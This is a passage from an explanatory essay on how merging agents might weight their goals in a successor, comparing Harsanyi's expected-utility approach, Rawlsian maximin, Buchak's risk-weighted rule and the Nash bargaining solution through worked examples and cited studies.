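Both agents would prefer a successor with the fixed weights to one that equalises their results. A doesn't mind risk and B does, so it makes sense for A to bear all of it, but equalising the results forces B to bear some.

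Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, distinguishes equal treatment before a lottery from equal treatment after it. The fixed weights give A and B equal expectations but may leave them with very different results. Manski observes that democratic societies usually insist on equal treatment afterwards, as when people with the same income and deductions owe the same tax. But they also accept jury selection and random tax audits, which treat people equally only before the draw. For A and B, insisting on equality afterwards would require a sacrifice that both would rather avoid.

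The designers could respond by having the successor maximise the smaller of the two expected utilities. With 0.5 or 1.5 units, this would do as well as the fixed weights. But it would violate the independence condition, as a choice between two divisions shows. One gives A 36% of the resources and the other gives it 84%. In the last two rows of the table, the successor first tosses a coin. A gets everything on heads, and the chosen division applies on tails.

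| Option | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 36% | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| A gets 84% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Coin toss: everything or 36% | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Coin toss: everything or 84% | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The successor prefers to give A 84% without the coin toss and 36% with it. The toss adds the same chance of the same result to both options, so under the independence axiom it shouldn't reverse the preference. It does because A's chance of getting everything makes B the worse-off agent in expectation.

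The reversal could lead the successor to abandon its own plan. Before the toss, it plans to give A 36% if the coin lands tails. If the coin does land tails and the successor compares the options again, it gives A 84% instead. B's expected utility before the toss is therefore 0.2 rather than the planned 0.4. The successor could avoid this by remembering the toss and sticking to its plan. A successor with fixed weights of 0.447 and 0.553 wouldn't need to, because it prefers to give A 36% with or without the toss.

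Harsanyi's aggregation theorem shows why neither way of building the minimum into the successor's objective works well. The smaller of two utilities isn't a weighted sum of them, so the successor must violate one of the theorem's premises. If it takes the minimum after the uncertainty is resolved, it can choose an option when both agents prefer another. If it takes the minimum of their expected utilities, it violates independence. It is therefore better for A and B to use maximin only to choose the weights.

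If their utilities were x and 1 − x, the frontier would be straight, and maximin would instead recommend drawing the weights by lottery, with an even chance for each goal.

### More than two agents

Suppose a third agent, C, joins the merger. C uses none of the resources, and the successor cannot raise C's utility above 0.4. As long as A and B each have at least 0.4, the lowest utility is 0.4. Maximin therefore ranks all divisions that give A between 40% and 84% of the resources equally, and would even allow the successor to destroy some of the resources.

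The lexical version of maximin, or leximin, breaks these ties. It first maximises the lowest utility, then the second lowest among the options that tie, and so on up to the highest. Since C's utility can't rise further, leximin then maximises the smaller of A's and B's utilities, and A again gets 61.8%. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that the positions depend on rank and not on names, so the second lowest can be A in one outcome and B in another.

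Rawls gives a lexical version of the difference principle but thinks that societies would rarely need it. He reasons that if the better off stood to gain a lot, there would surely be some way to help the worst off as well. This seems less likely in a merger, because an agent with a narrow goal may have no use for more resources.

Describing maximin as a preference for equality also takes more care when there are more than two agents. With two parties, Shenoy and Martin prove that the difference principle always picks the efficient distribution closest to equal. With more, they prove this only under a condition Rawls calls chain connection, which says that whenever a gain for the best off also helps the worst off, it helps everyone in between. Suppose one contract gives three agents holdings of 10, 4.5 and 4, and another gives them 7, 6 and 3. The difference principle picks the first because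 4 is more than 3, but the gap between the largest and smallest holdings is narrower in the second. Chain connection fails here because moving from the second contract to the first helps the top and bottom agents but hurts the middle one.

Leximin gives the agents another reason to choose weights once instead of building the rule into their successor. Suppose the successor ranks gambles by applying leximin to the agents' expected utilities. If C's expected utility is 0.4 either way, the successor prefers giving A 61.8% of the resources over an even split. But if the better division carries any risk of leaving C with nothing, even one in a trillion, C's expected utility falls below 0.4 and the successor prefers the even split. This violates the continuity condition, because no probability of that loss makes the two options equally good.

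## Expected utility or maximin: which rule is rational behind the veil

Suppose a representative of one of the two agents has to choose the merger weights without knowing which agent it represents. In the running example, a representative that assumes an equal chance of representing either agent and maximises expected utility will give A 75% of the resources. One that follows maximin will give A 61.8%. Much of the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls is about which of these rules is rational behind a veil of ignorance.

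*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres, 2021) traces both rules to the theory of decisions under complete ignorance. Under Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the chooser assigns equal probabilities and can then maximise expected utility. Under the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, the chooser uses no probabilities and acts as if Nature were an opponent who would always pick the worst result.

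Peres describes two other rules that political philosophers have mostly ignored. Under Leonard Savage's minimax regret, the chooser works out how much better they could have done in each case and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the running example, this rule gives the same result as maximin. Either agent could have had a utility of 1, so the shortfalls are 1 − u_A and 1 − u_B, and the larger one is smallest when the utilities are equal. Under Leonid Hurwicz's rule, the chooser takes a weighted average of the worst and best results, with more weight on the best if they are optimistic.

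We wouldn't need any of these rules if one division were better for both agents. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, uses an economic model of whole societies to show that if people's productive abilities differ enough, everyone is better off under utilitarianism than under Rawls's principles. The parties can then choose utilitarianism without settling how to treat uncertainty. This argument doesn't help on our two agents' fixed Pareto frontier, because A does better with 75% of the resources and B does better if A gets 61.8%.

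### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls didn't think that maximin was a good rule for uncertain choices in general. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and borrowed from William Fellner's work on probability three features that make it plausible:

- The chooser has good reason to discount any estimate of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
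- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when a choice has all three features to the highest degree, and Rawls argued that the original position comes close. The parties can't list the societies they might live in. Rawls's two principles already guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, so they have little reason to gamble for more. Other principles might permit slavery or serious violations of liberty in some circumstances.

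Rawls also observed that his two principles are those a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign their place in society. But he didn't want the parties to believe in such an enemy, because they shouldn't reason from false premises. The three features are supposed to justify the parties' caution on their own.

**Unreliable probabilities.** Behind a thin veil, A's and B's representatives lack only the chance of being A, and they have no evidence about it.

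Harsanyi had an answer to this that doesn't require evidence. He suggested that the equal chance could express the moral principle that everyone's interests should have the same weight at the outset. The philosopher Lara Buchak adopts this reading in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). If the representatives adopt it too, the 50% isn't an estimate, so they have no reason to discount it as unreliable.

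Rawls also favored caution because we are more reluctant to take great risks for our descendants than for ourselves. This reason applies to some extent to representatives, who also choose for someone else.

He also rejected the economist Francis Edgeworth's argument that self-interested people should accept utilitarian policies because their gains and losses will average out over many decisions. Rawls replied that this would work only if the decisions were small and fairly independent, and if people moved among social positions at random or the benefits rotated in some other way. Edgeworth's argument fits a merger even less well, since a merger happens once and A can't take a turn as B. But the case for expected utility doesn't depend on averaging. The VNM conditions apply to single gambles, so anyone who accepts them should maximise expected utility even in a choice they will never face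 again.

**Little to gain.** Maximin guarantees the representative a utility of 0.618. Equal weights give it 0.75 if it turns out to represent A and 0.5 if it turns out to represent B, so compared with maximin it stands to gain 0.132 or lose 0.118. The possible gain is slightly larger than the possible loss, and A values it as much as any other gain of that size.

An agent with a modest goal might fit the condition better. But if it cared little about resources above some minimum, its utility function would be nearly flat above that level, and an expected-utility maximiser would take that into account. Rawls couldn't put the point this way, because his parties don't know their utility functions.

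**Intolerable outcomes.** The worst result with equal weights is B's utility of 0.5. B would get the same from an even fight that wasted nothing, so this is hardly intolerable. The worst result might be intolerable in other mergers. On a straight frontier, the agent with less weight gets nothing, and in the running example A gets nothing if we double B's utilities. A representative might reasonably refuse to risk completely losing the goal it represents.

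But it could avoid that risk by guaranteeing a minimum and otherwise maximising expected utility. Buchak notes that when Rawls later compared his principles with a compromise of this kind, he relied mainly on the claim that the parties have little to gain above the minimum. That claim is weakest for agents like A.

So Rawls's own conditions give A and B only a weak argument for maximin. That argument is strongest when the weighted sum would wipe out one of the goals and the agents can't agree on a minimum.

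### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi (1975) begins *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* with an everyday choice. You live in New York and have been offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but to take the Chicago job you would have to fly there the next day.

| Choice | The plane crashes | The plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
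| New York job | Alive, with a poor job | Alive, with a poor job |
| Chicago job | Dead | Alive, with an excellent job |

Suppose you can stay in New York with a poor job or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst result of flying is death in a crash, so however much you want to go, maximin requires you to stay, even if the chance of a crash is one in a billion. If you instead maximise expected utility, and your utilities are 0 for death, 0.6 for the poor job and 1 for the excellent one, you will fly unless the chance of a crash is above 40%. Harsanyi adds that if you followed maximin, you could also never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

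Harsanyi blames this on maximin's violation of continuity. A bad result should stop mattering once its probability is small enough, but maximin gives it the same weight however improbable it is.

Rawls could reply that this choice doesn't meet his conditions, because you know that a crash is very unlikely and you have a lot to gain. Harsanyi accepted that maximin gives reasonable results in some situations, but he thought this happened only when it leads to nearly as much expected utility as the best option. He thought maximin was wrong whenever the two rules clearly disagreed.

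Harsanyi then turned to ethics, where maximin leads to the difference principle. In his best-known example, two patients are critically ill with pneumonia, and their doctor has only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months from the drug. The difference principle seems to require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thought common sense and utilitarianism both favour treating the otherwise healthy patient, who would gain much more.

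In another example, a society has met everyone's material needs and has some resources left that it can't divide. It can teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give remedial training to someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces. The difference principle again favours the person who is worse off. Harsanyi found it even more disturbing that this priority is absolute. Society would have to provide a very expensive treatment that helped the disabled person only slightly, even if many gifted students lost all higher education as a result.

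The running example gives a similar case if B's goal is so difficult that all the resources would give B a utility of only 0.1, on a scale that both agents accept. The utilities are then x for A and 0.1·√(1 − x) for B. Maximin makes them equal by giving B about 90% of the resources, which leaves each agent with a utility of 0.095. Equal weights would give A 99.75% of the resources, for a utility of 0.9975, and leave B with a utility of 0.005. Compared with equal weights, maximin lowers A's utility by about 0.9 and raises B's by 0.09.

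This example looks as bad for maximin as the antibiotic case, but it relies on the common scale. Harsanyi acknowledged that his examples also rely on comparisons between people, but we can be fairly confident that decades of healthy life are worth more than a few months of illness. We can be less confident that all the resources in the universe would do B only a tenth as much good as they would do A, and B could object that someone had just divided its numbers by ten.

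### Does maximin assume the worst?

Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between two free bets. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election, and the other pays $100 if the candidate doesn't. Refusing both would be irrational. If you take the first, you are acting as if the candidate has at least a 50% chance of winning, and if you take the second, as if the chance is 50% or less.

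In the same way, Harsanyi thought, people who follow maximin behind the veil act as if they were certain or almost certain to be the worst-off person. He saw no possible justification for such a belief.

That isn't quite right for A and B. A representative who was certain of being B would give B everything, but maximin gives B 38.2%. Which agent is worse off also depends on the division. A has the lower utility if it gets less than 61.8%, and B does if A gets more. An expected-utility maximiser who thought they had a 44.7% chance of being A would choose the maximin division, and that isn't a paranoid estimate.

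A better version of the objection is that if we read maximin choices as bets on identity, the odds change for no good reason. If B's utilities are only a tenth as large, an expected-utility maximiser would choose the maximin division only if they thought the chance of representing A was about 5%. But making B's goal harder to achieve doesn't make them any less likely to represent A.

Harsanyi also disputed Rawls's argument that the parties could justify maximin more easily to their descendants. He replied that if the original position had really happened, everyone except the worst-off person could complain that an ancestor had given too much priority to that person's interests. Someone might have lost a life-saving drug because of that priority. In the merger with a difficult goal, A would have a strong complaint of this sort.

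### Rawls's replies

Rawls responded in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that the criterion isn't meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. Harsanyi quotes him as saying that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle."

Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" and rewrote his examples on a larger scale. A country has to decide whether its medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. It faces a similar decision about education. He also asked whether moral principles were supposed to change above some number of people, and what could determine that number.

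Harsanyi was right that size alone can't matter. A more charitable reading is that Rawls was distinguishing between kinds of decision, since the difference principle is for designing institutions that shape whole lives. That would exclude the doctor example. It doesn't clearly exclude a national health system, so Harsanyi's larger examples still need an answer.

Rawls had already considered a similar objection in *A Theory of Justice*. Under the difference principle, whether the better off may gain a billion dollars could depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He illustrated the corresponding problem for maximin with a series of choices, one for each whole number n:

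| Option | Result in one case | Result in the other |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | n |
| Second | 1/n | 1 |

Maximin always picks the second option, because its worst outcome is 1/n and the first option's is 0. When n is a million, this means giving up a chance at a million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls agreed that this becomes irrational when n is large enough.

Rawls replied that such choices don't come up in a real society. The difference principle operates together with equal liberties and open positions. The higher earnings of the better off presumably cover the costs of their training and encourage them to perform better, which also helps the worst off. Education and competition then tend to reduce the gaps. Rawls thought principles of justice could rely on general facts like these and didn't need to work in every possible world.

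This is a reasonable defence of a principle for human societies, but it does little to help A and B, because nothing would narrow the gap after a merger. If B's goal is very difficult, the billion-for-a-penny problem can actually arise.

Rawls also warned against relying too much on counterexamples. He thought that every theory is probably wrong somewhere and that we should ask which one is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi agreed that counterexamples to minor details prove little, but his own targeted Rawls's most basic principle. He also thought that the two theories lead to similar choices in most everyday situations, so only unusual situations can show which is better.

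A more promising reply is to stop defending maximin as a rule for uncertain choices. In his 1974 paper, Rawls set out to defend maximin as a standard of fairness without relying on that rule. If his defense succeeds, the example of the job in Chicago is irrelevant, but the medical examples still matter because they test the standard of fairness directly.

Harsanyi allowed maximin a limited use in studies of taxation, where it can be a good approximation because it doesn't require detailed comparisons of people's utilities.

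### Buchak's middle position

Harsanyi thought that anyone who refused to use subjective probabilities would have to adopt maximin or one of its relatives. Buchak shows that someone can use probabilities and still be more cautious than an expected-utility maximiser. On her account, rational choice depends on three things: how much the chooser values each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how willing they are to accept worse results in bad cases in exchange for better results in good ones.

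A risk function r describes the third ingredient. To evaluate a gamble, we put its possible utilities in order from the worst, u₁, to the best. The risk-weighted expected utility is

u₁ + r(p₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + …

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ is the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The chooser is sure of getting u₁, so it counts in full. Each improvement on it counts according to the chance of receiving it, as adjusted by r. The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases.

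In one of Buchak's examples, someone with a dull but stable job, worth 4, considers joining a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing, which would be worth 1, and a 50% chance of moderate success, worth 4. There is also a 29% chance of great success, worth 6, and a 1% chance of amazing success, worth 7. The chance of getting at least 4 is therefore 80%, the chance of at least 6 is 30%, and the chance of 7 is 1%. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility:

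1 + 0.8·3 + 0.3·2 + 0.01·1 = 4.01.

This is just enough to justify the move. A more cautious person might have the risk function r(p) = p². The start-up is then worth

1 + 0.64·3 + 0.09·2 + 0.0001·1 = 3.10,

and they stay where they are. Maximin is the extreme case, in which r is 0 for anything less than certain.

With two equally likely positions, the formula becomes

worse utility + r(½)·(better utility − worse utility).

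This is Hurwicz's weighted average of the worst and best results, with r(½) as the weight on the best. The representative gives both positions equal weight if r(½) is 0.5, and gives the worse position more weight if r(½) is lower.

We can now apply this to the running example, writing r for r(½). If A gets more than 61.8% of the resources, A has the higher utility, and the division is worth

√(1 − x) + r·(x − √(1 − x)) = r·x + (1 − r)·√(1 − x).

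This is the weighted sum from the merger, with r as A's weight. As before, the best division gives B a utility of (1 − r)/(2r). A is better off than B only if this utility is less than 0.618, which requires r to be above 0.447.

If A gets less than 61.8%, B has the higher utility, and the division is worth

(1 − r)·x + r·√(1 − x).

A's weight is now 1 − r, which is at least 0.5 if the representative is cautious or neutral. With a weight that large, the representative should give A at least 75% of the resources, and will therefore keep moving resources to A at least until the utilities are equal.

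So if r is 0.447 or less, the representative chooses the maximin division, because it moves resources towards A when A has less than 61.8% and towards B when A has more. If r is between 0.447 and 0.5, the representative gives A slightly more than 61.8%, and at 0.5 it chooses Harsanyi's division.

| r(½) | A's share | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximin) | 62% | 0.62 |
| 0.25 (the cautious person above) | 62% | 0.62 |
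| 0.447 | 62% | 0.62 |
| 0.46 | 66% | 0.59 |
| 0.48 | 71% | 0.54 |
| 0.50 (expected utility) | 75% | 0.50 |
| 0.60 (a chooser who likes risk) | 89% | 0.33 |

Such different attitudes lead to the same division because which agent is better off changes at the point where their utilities are equal. From that point, moving a small amount of resources to A raises A's utility at a rate of 1 and lowers B's at a rate of 0.809. This makes A the better-off agent, so A's gain is weighted by r and B's loss by 1 − r. The move is worthwhile only if r is more than 0.809·(1 − r), which again means more than 0.447.

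A representative with an r(½) of 0.447 values an even chance of a utility of 1 or 0 as much as a certain 0.447, whereas an expected-utility maximiser values that chance at 0.5. In this example, a slightly cautious representative would therefore choose the same weights as one who cared only about the worst case.

This isn't true of every merger. Suppose B's utilities are again a tenth as large, and the representative's r(½) is 0.25. The representative then gives A 97.75% of the resources, close to the 99.75% that an expected-utility maximiser would give and far from the 9.5% that maximin would. In Rawls's series of choices, treating the outcomes as utilities, the same representative picks the safe option when n is 2 but switches to the risky one when n is 3, because the risky option is then worth 0.75 and the safe one 0.5. Buchak's rule therefore still favours the worse off, as maximin does,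 but avoids maximin's most absurd results.

### How cautious should a representative be?

Many risk functions are rational on Buchak's account, so we need another argument to choose one for use behind the veil. She starts from decisions we make for other people. In her example, an acquaintance has a shoulder injury that is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle slightly. You might risk heat on yourself, but if you don't know how your acquaintance feels about risk, it seems you should use ice.

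Taste works differently from attitudes to risk. If you are buying ice cream for someone and don't know whether they prefer chocolate or vanilla, neither is a safe default, and if you learned that most people like chocolate, you could sensibly buy that. But learning that most people would risk the heat doesn't entitle you to use it on someone who might be in the minority.

Buchak concludes that we should choose for strangers as if they had the most cautious attitude toward risk that is still reasonable, unless we know their actual attitude. If we apply this behind the veil, everyone's interests count, but the interests of the worse off count more. The resulting theory, which Buchak calls relative prioritarianism, lies between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. The most cautious reasonable attitude is less cautious than maximin, because someone who never drives for fear of an accident gives too much importance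 to the worst case.

Harsanyi would object that this chooser is irrational. He defended expected utility by appealing to "very compelling" postulates. The two he quoted are that preferences should be transitive and that a more valuable prize is better than a less valuable one with the same probability. Buchak's cautious person satisfies both but violates independence, one of the postulates that Harsanyi described as more technical and didn't state. Diamond's coin toss already gave some reason to question independence for collective choices, so Harsanyi needed to defend it more fully here. As with maximin, the violation does mean that A and B should use Buchak's rule only to choose the weights.

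A more serious difficulty is that A and B both satisfy the VNM conditions, so both have the neutral risk function r(p) = p. (B's square-root utility function already reflects its caution about resources.) The representatives behind a thin veil know this, and Buchak thinks we should normally use someone's attitude to risk when we know it. That would lead back to equal weights and 75% for A.

Buchak can reply that the veil is a special case. She treats the cautious attitude as a requirement of fairness, much like the equal chance, and lets people act on their real attitudes only after the veil lifts. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls likewise hides from the parties their own aversion to risk and any tendency to optimism or pessimism. Setting real attitudes aside makes sense for a society whose members disagree about risk, but it is less clear why A and B should accept a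 representative with an attitude that neither of them has.

### What people choose

A well-known experiment, which Peres describes, gives some evidence about how people handle these problems and bears on Rawls's distrust of probabilities. One urn contains 51 red balls and 49 white ones. Another contains 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. People choose an urn and win $10 if a ball drawn from it is red. They then choose again, this time winning if the ball is white.

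Many people pick the urn with the known mixture both times. No single probability can justify both choices, because preferring that urn for red implies that the other has less than a 51% chance of producing a red ball, and preferring it for white implies more than 51%. Many stick to their choices even after someone points out the inconsistency. In a 2012 study by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, which Peres also cites, this aversion to unknown odds weakened when people were assured that a random process would decide the outcome without human interference. According to Chung, the philosopher Orri Stefánsson has argued that parties with such an aversion would choose a form of egalitarianism behind the veil.

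The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested the veil more directly. In experiments they published with Cheryl Eavey in 1987, students in groups of five discussed four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, and maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. If a group agreed unanimously, its principle determined a set of incomes, and each member received one of them at random.

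Across these and later sessions, more than three quarters of the groups chose to maximise average income subject to a floor. Hardly any chose the difference principle, which maximises the lowest income. In the running example, a floor of 30% of the resources would leave A with 70%, which is between the two classic answers.

These results count against the prediction that people behind a veil will naturally choose the difference principle. They don't refute Rawls's argument about what is rational, because by his own conditions maximin was the wrong rule for these students. They were playing for small sums, so no outcome was intolerable, and they had good reason to want more than the minimum. The groups also had to agree on a principle, and a floor may have been popular because it was an easy compromise.

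Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Participants belonged to a group whose members harvested trees, some in much richer areas than others. They chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, either maximising the group's total harvest or giving priority to helping the worst-off members. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

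Participants behind the veil were more likely to choose to prioritise the worst off. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this, but these participants mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. So the study gives little support to maximin as a rule for looking after oneself under uncertainty. It fits better with Rawls's later approach, in which concern for the worst off is a standard of fairness with its own justification.

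Buchak also draws on a 1993 study of health care by the economist Erik Nord. Participants counted the interests of the worst off about five times as much as those of the best off, but most were much less cautious about risks to themselves. For two equally likely positions, weights of five to one would mean an r(½) of about 0.17, low enough to produce the maximin division in the running example. Buchak can explain the gap by holding that people may choose their own level of risk but should be cautious on behalf of others. An expected-utility maximiser behind Harsanyi's veil would treat the two cases alike.

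This is evidence for Buchak only if our intuitions about distribution are a guide to what is right. She accepts that they are, and follows Rawls in adjusting principles and judgments until they fit. Harsanyi could treat the same intuitions as mistakes, as many decision theorists treat the choices between urns. A survey can't settle that disagreement, because both sides can accept all of its results.

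### What language models might add

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that large language models could be useful subjects for such experiments. People can't really forget their class or sex, but a model has no single human identity to forget. Its training does, however, reflect some people's views much more than others'. In the abstract, Neuman announces data comparing people, base models (which have learned only to predict text), and models given further training to behave well. The draft proposes an experiment but contains no results, so it provides no evidence yet about which rule models prefer.

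The plan has some good features. A model would judge the same policy with no assigned identity, with a particular identity such as "rich" or "poor", and behind a veil. Other conditions would give it an equal chance of being each person, or a chance that depends on the size of each group. Neuman also proposes using invented groups (the Orins, Belans and Taves) so that a model can't repeat familiar opinions about real ones.

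The equal-chance condition is the most relevant to the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls. If models protected the worst off behind an ordinary veil but maximised the average once they had explicit probabilities, this would suggest that they had been cautious because they lacked probabilities. If they protected the worst off in both conditions, there would have to be another explanation, such as a concern for fairness or strong risk aversion.

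Even then, we couldn't infer the model's reasoning from its choice alone. A model that recommends redistribution might be applying the difference principle or maximising expected welfare. Neuman points out that it might also be averaging the opinions in its training data, or giving the sort of answer its later training rewarded. Comparing base models with tuned ones could help separate these explanations. If only the tuned models favoured the worst off, for example, the most likely cause would be their developers' choices, and we would have learned very little about what a rational agent would choose for itself.

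## The weights at which the two rules agree

In the original units, equal weights give A 75% of the resources and maximin gives it 62%. Measuring B's objective in smaller units, which makes its numbers larger, lowers A's share under equal weights and raises it under maximin, so the two rules should agree at some unit.

| B's utilities multiplied by | A's share under the equal-weight sum | A's share under maximin |
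|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 62% |
| 1.1 | 70% | 65% |
| 1.155 | 67% | 67% |
| 1.2 | 64% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 75% |

With a multiplier of k, maximin picks the division where x = k√(1 − x), and the sum picks the one where √(1 − x) = k/2. Both conditions hold only if x = 2(1 − x), which gives A two thirds of the resources.

This division is the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point, which here is that neither agent gets any resources. Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, lists the conditions from which John Nash derived it in 1950, none of which involves a sum or a minimum. The outcome must lie on the Pareto frontier and treat the agents alike if their positions are symmetrical. It must also stay the same if we change the unit or zero point of an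 agent's utilities, or remove options that the agents wouldn't have picked.

The two rules can agree beyond the running example. According to Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi first proved in 1959 that suitable units exist. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley later turned this result into a principle. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), he accepts an outcome as the value of a game only if some choice of units makes it both efficient, meaning that it has the largest total, and equitable, meaning that the benefit is shared equally. Matveenko credits Yaari's *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash* (1981) with interpreting these two criteria as utilitarian and egalitarian, respectively.

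### Why the rules agree

Harsanyi's rule needs a probability of being each agent and a unit for each agent's utility. Maximin needs a unit and a zero for each agent's utility. So if A and B have settled the probabilities and the zeros, both rules still need units, and the agents can choose units that make the rules agree.

Let g_A and g_B be the agents' gains over their zeros, and let p be the probability of being A. The general form of the Nash solution maximises

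g_A^p · g_B^(1 − p),

or equivalently the average logarithm of the gains,

p·log g_A + (1 − p)·log g_B.

The proof assumes that some outcome gives both agents a positive gain and that they can mix outcomes by lottery. It has four steps:

1. Find the outcome N with the highest average logarithm. We can start with any units, because multiplying an agent's gains by a constant only adds a constant to their logarithm.
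2. Rescale each agent's utility so that its gain at N is 1.
3. Suppose another outcome M had an average gain of 1 + ε. Replacing N with a lottery that has a small chance t of M would then raise the average gain by tε. For numbers close to 1, the logarithm rises at the same rate as the number itself, so the average logarithm would also rise by about tε. But N already has the highest average logarithm, so M can't exist, and N maximises the average gain.
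4. If some outcome gave both agents more than 1, its average would exceed 1, which step 3 rules out. N therefore maximises the smaller gain too.

In the running example with even chances, A's utility at the Nash solution is 0.667 and B's is 0.577. To make both equal to 1, we multiply A's utilities by 1.5 and B's by 1.732.

| A's share | A's rescaled utility | B's rescaled utility | Sum | Smaller of the two |
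|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.975 | 0.75 |
| 62% | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.998 | 0.93 |
| 67% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.000 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.13 | 0.87 | 1.991 | 0.87 |
| 89% | 1.33 | 0.58 | 1.911 | 0.58 |

The sum and the minimum are both highest when A gets two thirds. The multipliers amount to merger weights of 0.464 on A's original utility and 0.536 on B's.

Doubling B's numbers no longer changes which division is best, because it doubles the product for every division. B's multiplier falls from 1.732 to 0.866, which cancels the doubling.

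The probabilities still affect the weights. If the observer has a 60% chance of being A, the Nash solution gives A 75% of the resources, and the multipliers are 1.333 for A and 2 for B. Multiplying each agent's probability by its multiplier gives 0.8 in both cases, so this observer recommends equal weights on the original utilities. Each merger weight is a probability times a multiplier that sets the unit of utility, and the two can't be recovered from the weight alone.

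### When the units are unique

With three or more agents, many choices of units can make the rules agree. Suppose C joins the merger again, with a utility that doesn't depend on the resources and can't exceed 0.4. If we rescale C's utility so that its maximum is 0.001, C will be the worst-off agent under almost any division. The 75% division then maximises both the sum and the minimum, because nothing can raise C's utility further. With other units for A and B, almost any other division could maximise both.

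We can make the units unique by requiring all the agents to end up with the same gain. Suppose an outcome satisfies this condition and maximises the average gain, and choose the overall scale so that everyone's gain is 1. The logarithm's graph bends downwards, so the average logarithm of any set of gains is at most the logarithm of their average. No outcome has an average gain above 1, so none has an average logarithm above 0. The equal outcome has an average logarithm of exactly 0, so it is the Nash solution, which is the outcome that maximises the average logarithm.

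Only one set of gains maximises the average logarithm, because if two different sets did, a mixture of them would do better than either. This fixes the units, apart from a common multiplier that makes no difference. C's multiplier is then 2.5, and A again gets two thirds. A and B don't need the extra condition when they merge without C, because maximin already makes their utilities equal.

The rules can also agree without determining the division. If the utilities are x and 1 − x, the Nash solution gives each agent half, but the fitted weights are equal, so every division has the same weighted sum. The agents still need a lottery over weights or some other way to break the tie.

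### Is the Nash solution closer to Harsanyi or Rawls?

For two agents, the Nash solution always falls within the range between the equal-weight sum and maximin. *Fairness, Efficiency, and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Rachmilevitch 2011) proves that it is the only rule with this property that is also unaffected by changes in the unit of either agent's utility. A and B therefore have good reason to consider it if they find both the sum and maximin plausible but don't trust any particular unit.

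It's less clear which answer the Nash solution is closer to. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, considers objectives that mix the sum with the minimum, after scaling each agent's best outcome to 1. Such an objective selects the Nash solution only if it puts at least half its weight on the sum. In the running example, the weights would be about 0.87 on the sum and 0.13 on the minimum.

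A 2023 paper by Rachmilevitch uses a different test. At the Nash solution, we divide the rate at which an agent's utility rises with its resources by that utility, which gives the same ratio for both agents. The Nash solution is closer to the utilitarian division if this ratio is below 1 and closer to the egalitarian one if it is above 1. In the running example, the ratio is 1.5, so the test puts the Nash solution closer to maximin. The shares suggest the same, since the Nash share of 67% is nearer to the maximin share of 62% than to the utilitarian share of 75%.

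But the result of the second test depends on counting all the resources as one unit. If we counted the same resources as two units, the ratio would be 0.75 and the result would reverse. So A and B shouldn't conclude much from the claim that the Nash solution favours one side of the debate.

With three agents, the Nash solution need not lie between the other two solutions. If the agents' utilities are 3, 2 and 1 times their shares of the resources, maximizing the sum gives everything to the first agent, and maximin gives the second agent 27%. The Nash solution gives each agent a third, so the second agent does better than under either of the other rules.

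### Which do people prefer?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum with the product directly. They asked American adults to imagine advising a local health department on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
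|---|---|---|---|
| First | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Second | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Third | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. Other scenarios involved waiting times, travel times or years of life. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw bar charts whose area represented the sum, three-dimensional boxes whose volume represented the product, or both.

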